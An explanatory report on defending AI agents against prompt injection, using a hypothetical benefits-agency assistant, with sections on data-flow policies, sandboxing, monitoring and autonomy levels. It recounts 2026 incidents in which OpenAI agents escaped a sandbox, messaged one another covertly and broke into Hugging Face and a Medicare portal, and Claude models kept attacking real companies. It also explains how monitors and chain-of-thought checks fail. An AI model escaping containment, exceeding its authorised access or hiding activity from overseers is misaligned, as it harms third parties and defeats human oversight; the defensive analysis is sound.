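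The design also restores a function that the permissions rule removed. After the model has read a stranger's email, code can look up a payment date. The date can go only to the claimant's recorded address, and the model that read the email never sees it.

The agency loses flexibility. A claimant who asks about her payment and mentions that her husband has died needs more than a standard sentence, but the model may still choose "payment date". An email with two requests fits none of the procedures. Staff also have to write the procedures and update them when the rules change. The assistant no longer chooses its own steps, so it is barely an agent by the usual definition. This is probably a worthwhile trade-off for routine correspondence.

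### Measuring the lost usefulness

Researchers have since tried to preserve more of an agent's freedom by restricting the movement of data instead of fixing the agent's steps in advance. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such system, FORGE. It records which information contributed to each later piece of information, and ordinary code checks that record against a policy. One policy tested, "toxic flow", blocks the agent from sending data out when untrusted text and sensitive data have combined. The other, the Bell-LaPadula model, limits what a program may read and write according to its security clearance.

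An agent whose prompt only told it not to leak data failed in all five attacks. It failed in none of them under toxic flow or under Bell-LaPadula with a "secret" clearance. The agent completed the harmless task every time in every configuration. The average running time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, and the cost stayed below half a US cent per scenario.

Five trials on one harmless task provide very little evidence about lost usefulness. The agency's work would severely test the toxic flow policy, because almost every reply combines a stranger's email with a confidential record. Applied literally, the policy would block most of the assistant's correspondence. The agency would have to add an exception for the claimant's recorded address, and the system's security would then depend on that exception.

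*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes moving such policies out of the agent and into the databases and other systems that hold the data. The agency could then write one rule for case records and apply it to every agent, including any it bought later. An early version, FlowGuard, added little delay, but extending the idea to agents in general still requires much research.

### False facts and bad rules

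None of these designs can verify that permitted information is true. If a claimant understates her income in an email, a quarantined model may extract the false figure accurately, and the program will use it as designed. An out-of-date page in the handbook will produce a wrong answer about the rules. A hostile email can also distort the draft reply, for instance by causing it to give the claimant a fraudster's telephone number to ring. Code could remove telephone numbers that do not belong to the agency, but only if its developers had anticipated this attack.

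Policies can also be wrong, as the allow list in EchoLeak was. The redesigned assistant relies on the email address in the claimant's record. Suppose a fraudster phones the agency, pretends to be the claimant and persuades a caseworker to change that address. The next "payment date" reply then goes to the fraudster, even though the code has followed its rule correctly. The agency can prevent this only by guarding changes to email addresses as carefully as changes to bank accounts, but nothing in the assistant's code would show that the two are connected.

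## Sandboxing and separation

The casework assistant has to open files from strangers, and a malformed PDF can sometimes take over the program that reads it. Filters on the model's input and rules about its output would be little help against such a takeover, because the attacker's code would be running alongside them on the agency's server. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach, so it reduces what the attacker gains from a takeover but does not prevent one.

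### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can restrict six things. The table shows how the agency might set each one for the small program that extracts text from attachments, which needs very little to do its job.

| Restriction | Setting for the program that reads attachments |
|---|---|
| Code execution | It runs the agency's text extractor and cannot start other programs |
| Files | It sees one attachment and an empty folder for the result |
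| Network | It cannot open any connection |
| Credentials | It holds no passwords, keys or tokens |
| Memory between sessions | The agency erases everything after each attachment |
| Contact with other agents | It returns text to the harness and can leave messages nowhere else |

Permissions define what an identity may do. If a thief copies the assistant's access token, the permissions go with it to the thief's own computer, where the agency's sandbox has no effect. Malicious code in an attachment may have no identity of its own, and so no permissions to withdraw, but the sandbox still confines it. A filter checks whether content looks hostile, while a sandbox applies the same limits to a genuine bank letter and a forged one.

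### The main techniques

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but the program shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system. It uses more memory and starts more slowly, but the program inside shares less with the rest of the machine, so fewer flaws could let it escape. The agency might run the harness in a container and open each attachment in its own virtual machine, which it then deletes. This would protect the server, the other claimants' attachments and the harness's keys.

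The harness needs to contact the inbox, the case records, the handbook, the payment system and the company that supplies the model. If the agency puts these on an allow list and blocks all other outgoing traffic, an attacker who takes over the harness will find it much harder to send the records to an outside server. But every system on the list is a possible way out, as the approved Teams address was in EchoLeak, so the agency has to check what each one can itself reach.

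Separate sessions protect claimants from one another. The harness should start each email with an empty context window and no notes from earlier emails. Otherwise, an instruction planted in one attachment could affect the next person's case, or one claimant's address could appear in a reply to another. The assistant won't remember that a claimant wrote last week, but that information belongs in the case record, where a caseworker can enter it.

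The agency can also divide the work between agents. NCC Group criticises the common design in which one model can call every function in any context, because it creates a single point of failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend defining separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries. In the casework assistant, the reader would open emails but have no connection to the records or the payment system. Those connections would belong to the actuator, which would never receive an email.

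This protects the tools only if the reader passes on very little, since a free-form summary could include the planted instruction. An encrypted connection between the two agents would still deliver that instruction intact. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, a 2025 position paper, argues that two emerging standards for connecting agents, Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, focus mainly on matters such as authentication and transport, and less on agents that follow instructions blindly. The four fixed values in the redesigned assistant are a much safer handover because none of them can contain an instruction.

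The May 2026 guidance recommends isolating agents in enclaves where they cannot write to logs. The harness and the payment system would send their records to a separate server that allows new entries but not changes or deletions, and the assistant would have no credentials for it. This protects the agency's evidence and would have preserved the firewall logs in the guidance's security-patch scenario.

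### A deliberate opening

Even if all these barriers worked perfectly, the forged bank letter could still redirect the claimant's money, because the agency put the payment system on the allow list. Preventing this by sandboxing would mean removing the agent's access to the payment system, which is a decision about what the agent should be allowed to do. Sandboxing protects everything the agent was never supposed to touch, but the tools it is allowed to use need other controls. Splitting reader from actuator helps here only because the model that reads the letter no longer has the payment tool.

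Even the things an agent should never touch are protected only if the barrier around them exists and holds. Three incidents disclosed between July and September 2026 tested this.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents' actions ran on isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which OpenAI's technical report describes as a secure environment. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that controls were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and that agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. However, the agents could install software from an internal package service that had its own internet connection.

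The agents escaped the sandbox through this service. From May they used it to leave each other messages, and they exploited flaws in it to make it contact the internet for them. The service was a confused deputy, like the Teams service in EchoLeak.

In July the agents searched other companies' systems for answers to their test tasks. They entered a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

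Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing who was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection the next day.

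Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several early signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity brought down the package service in early July, the people leading the response did not know what those observations meant. They rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

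OpenAI has since introduced more isolated sandboxes for code that its models write. It has also added network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service should not open a path to the internet on its own. It is developing continuous tests that simulate attacks on these barriers. It paused some training while it made the changes.

### Anthropic's open test environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

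In the tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, and neither company knew that the machines were online.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
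- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early but rejected it, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The research model broke into the system, then stopped once it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic finds the pattern mildly encouraging because the newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not an experiment.

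The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the time it published had not noticed them. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so a spot check of 1,000 random runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six.

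Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of its tests, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside suppliers. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also lists a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

### The Medicare portal

The third case was the last to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in late November, describes the agent as internal and without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute, so it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency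 responsible for Medicare.

This agent's task apparently required access to the web, so it was not in a sealed environment. The boundary that failed was the government's portal, which Services Australia relied on to publish some statistics and keep other files private. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the private files as well. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials.

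OpenAI identified the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by writing to an inbox for public tip-offs, which the agency's security staff did not check until the next afternoon. The Australian government had not detected the breach on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "took actions we did not intend" on several government websites.

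At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Kwon said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case, in which an agent had accessed a crime research database. The alarm evidently shortened the delay in reporting but did not prevent the access.

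In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the government plans to require breaches to be reported within a set time and to have a regulator that can test models independently.

### Old mistakes and stronger models

Anthropic's case was a configuration error that left a sentence in the prompt as the only thing keeping the models off the internet. A network that blocked outgoing traffic by default would have stopped all six runs, whatever the models believed about their surroundings. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The affected organisations had also neglected known security practices, since the models broke into their systems with basic methods such as exploiting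 weak passwords.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and contrasts them with OpenAI's. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing them this way, but its account of the open connection supports the description. The models' capability still affected how much harm the mistake did, since a weaker model on the same machines might have failed the exercise without harming anyone.

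The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through several previously unknown flaws, which routine updates could not fix because no patches existed yet. The agents were also extremely persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. An agent that keeps trying an impossible task has a lot of time to look for flaws in its sandbox. Of the three cases, this one is the best evidence that stronger models need stronger isolation.

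But older mistakes gave the agents their opportunity. OpenAI let supposedly offline sandboxes write to a shared service that was online. A read-only copy of approved packages, on a machine with no internet connection, would have left a much smaller opening. People outside OpenAI made mistakes too. OpenAI describes an agent discovering an exploit on Modal, but Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that the platform's own isolation held (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Bubna is right, the agent needed very little skill for that step.

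The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This is useful only if the agents judge independently, and the messages between agents indicate that they may not. In July one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, so agents do not always follow each other. Still, an organisation that relies on several agents to approve an action should prevent them from communicating before they decide. The May guidance had warned that a compromised agent might operate through hidden channels, and the first message in OpenAI's package service dates from 12 May, eleven days after the guidance was published.

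The Medicare case mostly shows the limits of network isolation. An allow list for research into health spending would probably have included the portal. As with the payment tool, the agent misused a connection it had for a legitimate reason. Cutting the agent off from the web would have prevented this but made the task impossible. The usual remedy would have been to repair or retire the portal, which Infobae describes as old. After being refused data from one site, however, the agent looked for a flaw in another, which ordinary software does not do.

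### From the laboratory to a benefits agency

All three cases involved developers' internal agents running without the full safeguards of released products. In two of them, the developer had instructed the models to attack something. The casework assistant answers emails with four tools, and nobody asks it to find security flaws. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and harness in the same cyber test could cut a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its tests. Both are the companies' own claims, but they make it likely that the incidents overstate the risk of a breakout from an ordinary deployment.

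In these cases, no outsider was trying to turn the laboratories' agents against their developers, but the agency must expect fraudsters to write to its assistant. Fraudsters don't need a model that can defeat a sandbox if a persuasive letter can make the assistant use the payment tool. The agency would therefore gain more from restricting that tool than from moving the assistant into a stronger virtual machine, though it should still isolate the program that opens attachments.

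It can also test its barriers easily by having staff try to reach a blocked address from inside each sandbox, before launch and after every change to the network. The May guidance goes further and recommends regular assessments of whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including communication barriers. The simple check may be enough for the attachment reader, since any successful connection is a fault. It is much less informative for the harness, whose permitted connections lead to other systems with connections of their own.

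A benefits agency may also be affected by agents that it does not run, as Services Australia was. These agents can reach its public website and old reporting tools, and sandboxing the agency's own assistant does not protect those systems.

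## Monitoring, logging and stopping an agent

Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by reviewing records of old test runs. Keeping such records while an agent works is called logging. Monitoring means looking for trouble while the agent is running, and auditing means checking afterwards, for example by comparing a month of account changes with what claimants requested. An agency that only keeps logs may be able to explain a theft, but it will not notice one unless it also monitors the agent or audits its work. Intervention means acting on a problem by pausing the agent, revoking its access or undoing its changes.

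### The agent that deleted the firewall logs

One scenario in the May 2026 guidance involves all four activities. An organisation uses an agent to install security patches and lets it write almost anywhere in the file systems of company devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to patch every device and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Firewall logs show which network connections a device allowed or blocked, so the insider has used the agent to delete evidence that an investigator would want.

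The agent's own log would still contain the insider's request and the delete commands, unless the agent could also write to that log. Monitoring could have raised an alarm at the first deletion, because installing a patch does not require deleting logs. An audit would have found the gap later, perhaps too late to recover the missing entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend quarantining every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the deletion and still let the patch through.

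### What to record

ANSSI asks organisations to log users' queries, any processing of a query before it reaches the model, calls to plugins and additional data, what the output filters did, and the final response. It stresses the difference between what a user typed and what the model received, because an investigator needs both to reconstruct an event. The Five Eyes agencies add memory, messages between agents, and changes in identity or privilege. The table applies the combined list to the forged bank letter.

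| Record | What it would show an investigator |
|---|---|
| The email, and the exact text that the harness sent to the model | The planted paragraph, even if a caseworker could not see it |
| The model's output before and after filtering | Whether a filter changed or removed anything |
| Tool calls, with their values and results | The new account number and the time of the change |
| Data retrieved, with its source | Which case record and handbook passages the model had read |
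| Changes of identity or privilege | Whether the assistant already had the right to change accounts or had just gained it |
| Memory and messages between agents | Whether text from the letter reached another agent or a later case |

The harness should write these entries, because a misled model may describe its own actions wrongly. But if an outside company runs a tool, the agency's log contains only the request and the reply. The payment system should keep its own log with the same case numbers, so that an investigator can match the two logs.

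Such a log is also a second copy of the case files. It would hold what claimants tell the agency about illnesses, debts and deaths in the family, along with their bank details. ANSSI warns that logging user data must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, particularly on how long an organisation keeps the data. But deleting the log early can remove evidence that an investigation needs. A claimant may not notice a missing payment for a month, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to identify its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal.

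The agency could, for example, delete the full text after three months and keep a shorter record for longer. The shorter record would contain the time, the tool, the old and new account numbers and a reference to the email. It would still contain personal data, but much less. An investigator could learn from it what changed and which email preceded the change, though perhaps not which words the model had followed.

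The volume of logs is an easier problem to solve. The harness sends the model the whole context window at every step. If the agency handles 2,000 emails a day in five steps each, a log that stores every prompt in full will gain 10,000 copies of the system prompt daily. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents' logs as often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful information harder to find. The agency can store each version of the system prompt once and record only the new text at each step, without losing information.

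### Rules, baselines and a second model

A detection rule describes a suspicious event in advance. A rule against deleting files in a log folder would have caught the insider's request with almost no effort. For the casework assistant, a rule could raise an alarm when two unrelated claimants' payments start going to the same account. Rules miss whatever their authors did not foresee, and rules broad enough to cover more cases can go off constantly. In *StepShield* (2026), which tested detectors for rogue agents, fixed rules caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. More formal methods have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but went off in 29.3% of the harmless runs.

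A behavioural baseline is a description of what an agent normally does. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that identifies stable patterns in how an agent carries out its work, then checks new runs against the conditions attached to those patterns. It might detect that the casework assistant had changed an account without first looking up the claimant's record. In the patch scenario, a check against the baseline would flag the deletions if the agent had never deleted logs before, but not if IT staff regularly had it delete old ones.

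The forged bank letter leads to the same tool calls as a genuine request, so it breaks no pattern. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unauthorised agents on company computers, describes a similar difficulty. It paired an agent with a harmless twin that ran the same script in the same way and differed only in the remote service it contacted. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither. A genuine request and a forged one differ in who sent them, so the agency's detector needs evidence about the sender, such as whether the claimant logged in.

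A second model can check whether a run makes sense without a list of forbidden events. The Five Eyes agencies suggest having a secondary agent check new tasks against policy before they start. In *StepShield*, a model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless behaviour, far better than the fixed rules did.

Model judges did much worse in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which looked for runs where an agent falsely claimed to have succeeded. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the strongest judge found 13% of these false successes. A small statistical classifier that examined the structure of the run found 72%, though half of its alarms were false. The results are compatible because a false claim of success is a different problem from a rogue action, so an organisation shouldn't assume that a judge that is good at finding one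 will be good at finding the other.

The judge was also slow, taking about four seconds per check compared with about a thousandth of a second for the classifier. Checking a million tool calls a day would require about 46 judges running continuously. The judge is also a language model, so if it reads the forged letter to decide whether the account change was justified, the letter may mislead it too.

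### What failed calls can reveal

David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A fraudster's first email might lead the assistant to call the bank-details tool without a claim number, or to request a record it isn't allowed to open. The call fails, and the fraudster rewrites the email. Three such failures in an hour, each following an email from an unfamiliar address, would justify an alarm before any money moved.

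The value of stopping an agent after failed tool calls depends on why the calls fail. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that, among other checks, stopped an agent at its second tool error. The study covered wrong answers, not attacks. In one set-up, 85% of the runs stopped by this check would have ended in a wrong answer, compared with 56% of runs overall. When the harness showed the model each tool's expected format, badly formed calls largely disappeared, and the check applied to only 2.7% of runs.

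Format errors will probably become a weaker warning sign as agents improve. Refusals by the policy decision point should remain informative, because a correctly formatted call can still request something the assistant is not allowed to do. This is another reason for narrow permissions, since an assistant that is allowed to do almost anything will rarely have a call refused. Even so, a fraudster who knows which model the agency uses could build a similar assistant and practise on it, so the first email the agency receives might succeed.

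### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large organisation's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful calls caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector classifies 99% of calls correctly, because there are 9,999 harmless calls for every harmful one. Even a small error rate on harmless calls therefore produces far more false alarms than real ones. If each alarm took three minutes to check, staff would need about 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless call in 10,500.

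*StepShield* includes the same calculation for its own detectors. In its test data, 8.1% of cases were rogue. At that rate, 60% of the model judge's alarms would be real, compared with about 9% for the fixed rules. *StepShield* calls the rate realistic, but an agency would surely switch off an agent that went wrong in one case in 12. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would raise about 56,000 false alarms per million calls, and fewer than 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

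Narrowing the agent's task can improve these figures without a better detector. Suppose only 10,000 of the million calls change a bank account, and the organisation has restricted the other tools so that they can't do serious harm. All 100 harmful calls are then account changes, and the detector can ignore everything else. A narrow task also tends to be more uniform, which may make abnormal calls easier to detect. The last row of the table assumes that the false alarm rate falls to 0.1% for this reason.

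| What the detector checks | Calls checked | Harmful calls caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call by a broad agent | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Account changes only | 10,000 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Account changes only, with fewer false alarms | 10,000 | 95 | 10 | 91% |

Good prevention again lowers the share of alarms that are real. If requiring claimants to log in to confirm a new account stopped 99 of the 100 harmful calls, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would still raise about 100 false alarms a day for the one remaining attack. Under 1% of its alarms would be real, as with the broad agent. The organisation would still be much better off, because it would have 100 alarms to check instead of 10,000 and far less to lose if it missed a real one.

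### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

The response to an alarm should also depend on how many false alarms there are. If every alarm shut down the broad agent, it would hardly ever run. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to deal with, but that innocent users lose trust within a day in a detector that keeps interrupting them. The benefits agency could respond to a weak alarm by delaying one account change until the next morning, and shut down the whole assistant only for something unmistakable, such as ten claimants' payments going to one account. Limited responses also make the service harder to sabotage, because anyone can set off alarms by sending suspicious emails.

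Limits on rate and spending work even when no problem is detected. If the assistant normally changes about 30 accounts a day, the payment system could refuse to change more than 40. This would limit the size of a theft, though it would not stop a small one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks. A cap on model spending would also have cut short the repeated handoffs between agents in their structural scenario.

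Revoking credentials blocks an agent's next tool call even if the model does not follow an instruction to stop. The agency also has to revoke the access of any sub-agents and cancel jobs already waiting in other systems. If the payment system sends payment instructions to the bank at noon, revoking the assistant's token at 12:05 will not cancel them. Agents can do a lot of damage before a person reacts, so the May 2026 guidance recommends restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

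The guidance also recommends a safe default state, in which an agent stops when it is uncertain and refers the situation to a person. Stopping can also harm legitimate users. If the assistant freezes all account changes, it blocks fraudsters but also leaves a claimant whose old account has closed without payments. ANSSI therefore recommends a procedure for meeting business needs without the AI system. At the benefits agency, this means keeping enough caseworkers who know how to change accounts themselves.

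In the May guidance, rollback means returning an agent to a version known to behave well. This can prevent further harmful actions, but it does not undo those the agent has already taken. The payment system can restore a claimant's old account number only if it kept a record of the number. It can't recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn, and nobody can take back an address disclosed in an email. The organisation in the patch scenario can restore its firewall logs only if it has a copy that the agent could not reach.

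A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. The agency could wait three days before sending the first payment to a new account, and text the claimant on the phone number already on file. This might make one payment to an honest claimant a few days late, but it would give a victim of fraud time to object. The Five Eyes agencies ask organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards for agents mature.

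### Whether an agent's written reasoning is evidence

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The Five Eyes agencies recommend monitoring this reasoning and flagging any mismatch between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) consider the method promising in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that future models might be harder to monitor.

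In March 2026, OpenAI found that its models could barely control what they wrote in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. This was reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning cannot easily disguise it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has much more control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI now regards visible reasoning as a less dependable signal and is investigating alternatives. In a later study described by Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers caution that control over reasoning does not prove an intent to deceive. They want checks on a model's actions, results and internal processes as well as its reasoning.

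Seeing the reasoning can make a monitor less accurate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another for violations. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible justification may have made some violations look acceptable, but OpenAI has not explained the difference or published the number of cases. Other researchers have found situations in which reading the reasoning helped. For the benefits agency, the harness's record of a tool call is good evidence of what the assistant did. If the model wrote that the claimant had asked for the change, an investigator should check the email to confirm it.

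### Threat intelligence and staff awareness

Two of BSI and ANSSI's six principles, threat intelligence and awareness, depend on what people know. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. In conventional security, it often includes exact details that software can block automatically, such as the address of a hostile server. An injected instruction has no fixed form, so a shared list of known attack texts would miss new wordings, as any deny list would.

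Some details of an attack are harder for a fraudster to change than others. If another public body reports a bank account that received stolen benefits, the agency's payment system can block payments to that account, however the next email is worded. Descriptions of attack methods are also useful, because a developer who has read about EchoLeak, for example, can check whether their own assistant's answers load images from external servers.

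The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that threat intelligence for agents is still developing. They say the main public catalogues, OWASP's top ten and MITRE ATLAS, focus on weaknesses in language models, while industry reports focus on people misusing AI platforms, so both may miss attacks specific to agents. The best evidence that sharing information helps comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find the break-ins there.

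The evidence for raising awareness is much weaker. David C says a key first step is for developers to know that prompt injection exists, and notes that some courses on building AI systems still leave it out. He also wants risk owners to understand that no product will remove the risk. ANSSI says the German-French paper is meant to raise awareness among IT professionals, and Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* lists training among the recommendations of another joint report. The NCSC paper, ANSSI's 2024 recommendations and the May 2026 guidance cite no measurements of whether training reduces incidents.

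The 2026 incidents offer some indirect support for good reporting routes, and less for general training. At both OpenAI and Services Australia, there were warnings that the people who needed to act on them did not see or understand until later. Better communication might have helped in both cases.

Training would probably help the benefits agency's developers and managers more than its caseworkers. The developers and managers decide whether the assistant has the bank-details tool, and caseworkers often cannot spot an injection from the draft alone.

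## Degrees of autonomy and the case for limiting them

The benefits agency can stop the casework assistant from redirecting payments by removing its bank-details tool. It could instead keep the tool and have a person decide whether to allow each use. This would reduce the assistant's autonomy, which is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding in between. Public bodies in Europe, the Five Eyes countries and Singapore all advise limiting autonomy in some uses, but they set different limits.

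### Capability, access and speed

Capability, which is how well a system performs a task, is separate from autonomy. If the agency used the strongest model on the market only to draft replies, and caseworkers decided whether to send each one, the assistant would be very capable but have almost no autonomy. A twenty-line script might run every night and pay each supplier's invoice that matches an order. The script can't read a letter, but it is highly autonomous because nobody approves the payments.

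The nightly payment script is a hard case because it meets only half the definition. It makes payments unsupervised, but a programmer chose the rule it follows, and an auditor can read the code to work out what it will pay. An agent also chooses its own steps, and nobody can determine those choices in advance. The argument for limiting an agent's autonomy is therefore not a reason to stop running the script.

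Access is what a system can reach, and autonomy is how much it can do without asking. An assistant that can open every case record in the country, but only to answer an auditor's questions, has enormous access and little autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that can edit only one field in one database but does so without asking.

Speed is also distinct from autonomy. A fraud filter may score 10,000 payments in a second, but it has little autonomy if they then wait in a queue for a clerk to review. An agent that spends a weekend reading a claimant's file and then closes her claim is slower but more autonomous, because no person made the decision.

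Permissions restrict access and rate limits restrict speed, but autonomy falls only when a person makes a decision that the system would otherwise make. Access and speed still matter to autonomy because they determine how much damage an unsupervised mistake can do. A capable agent may also extend its own access, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their sandbox.

### A scale with four levels

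*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for engineers who use language models to develop complex products. The scale adapts the levels of driving automation, in which control passes gradually from the driver to the car.

- **Level 0, assisted.** The model improves what the user gives it, for example by correcting a caseworker's own letter.
- **Level 1, guided.** The model suggests actions or ideas of its own, and a person approves each one before anything happens.
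- **Level 2, supervised.** The model carries out defined tasks itself, while people monitor it and can step in.
- **Level 3, fully automated.** The model's output takes effect without human oversight.

The largest change comes between levels 1 and 2, because level 2 is the first at which work goes ahead while the person responsible is away.

Otten and colleagues combine these levels with the impact of a wrong output. Low impact means that the consequences are minimal or reversible. Medium impact means that a mistake can spread into later steps and affect cost, safety or quality. High impact means that the output directly influences how a system behaves or how sensitive data is used, and a failure can have severe consequences.

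Each combination falls into one of four risk classes. Minimal-risk uses need only the usual quality checks, while low-risk uses need continuous monitoring. Medium-risk uses need validation before deployment and a person to confirm the results. High-risk uses need comprehensive validation, a fallback, and safeguards against uncontrolled actions, and people must be able to oversee them at all times.

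The table places the casework assistant's functions on this scale. The placements follow the descriptions by Otten and colleagues, who did not make them themselves.

| Function | Autonomy level | Impact of a mistake | Risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the handbook | 3: nobody checks the search | Low: a caseworker loses a few minutes | Low |
| Save a draft reply | 1: a caseworker approves every reply | Medium: a wrong date may mislead a claimant | Low |
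| Look up a case record | 3: nobody approves the look-up | High: the data is sensitive | High |
| Change a bank account | 3: the change takes effect at once | High: a claimant may lose her income | High |
| Sort an email into one of four categories (redesigned version) | 2: staff see the resulting draft and can correct it | Low: at worst, a claimant gets the wrong standard reply | Low |

The scale puts looking up a record in the same class as changing a bank account. That is too coarse for the benefits agency, since an unnecessary look-up may harm nobody if the data goes no further. The scale also ignores how often the system acts, so an assistant that changes 30 accounts a day gets the same grade as one that changes one a month. Otten and colleagues relate their two dimensions to severity and controllability, two of the three usual factors in established safety standards. They treat the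 third, exposure, as a matter of how widely people use the model.

A more important limitation for security is that the framework is based on the consequences of a mistake by the model in a given function, whereas an attacker who controls the model can choose the function. The benefits agency should therefore grade the whole assistant by its most dangerous tool.

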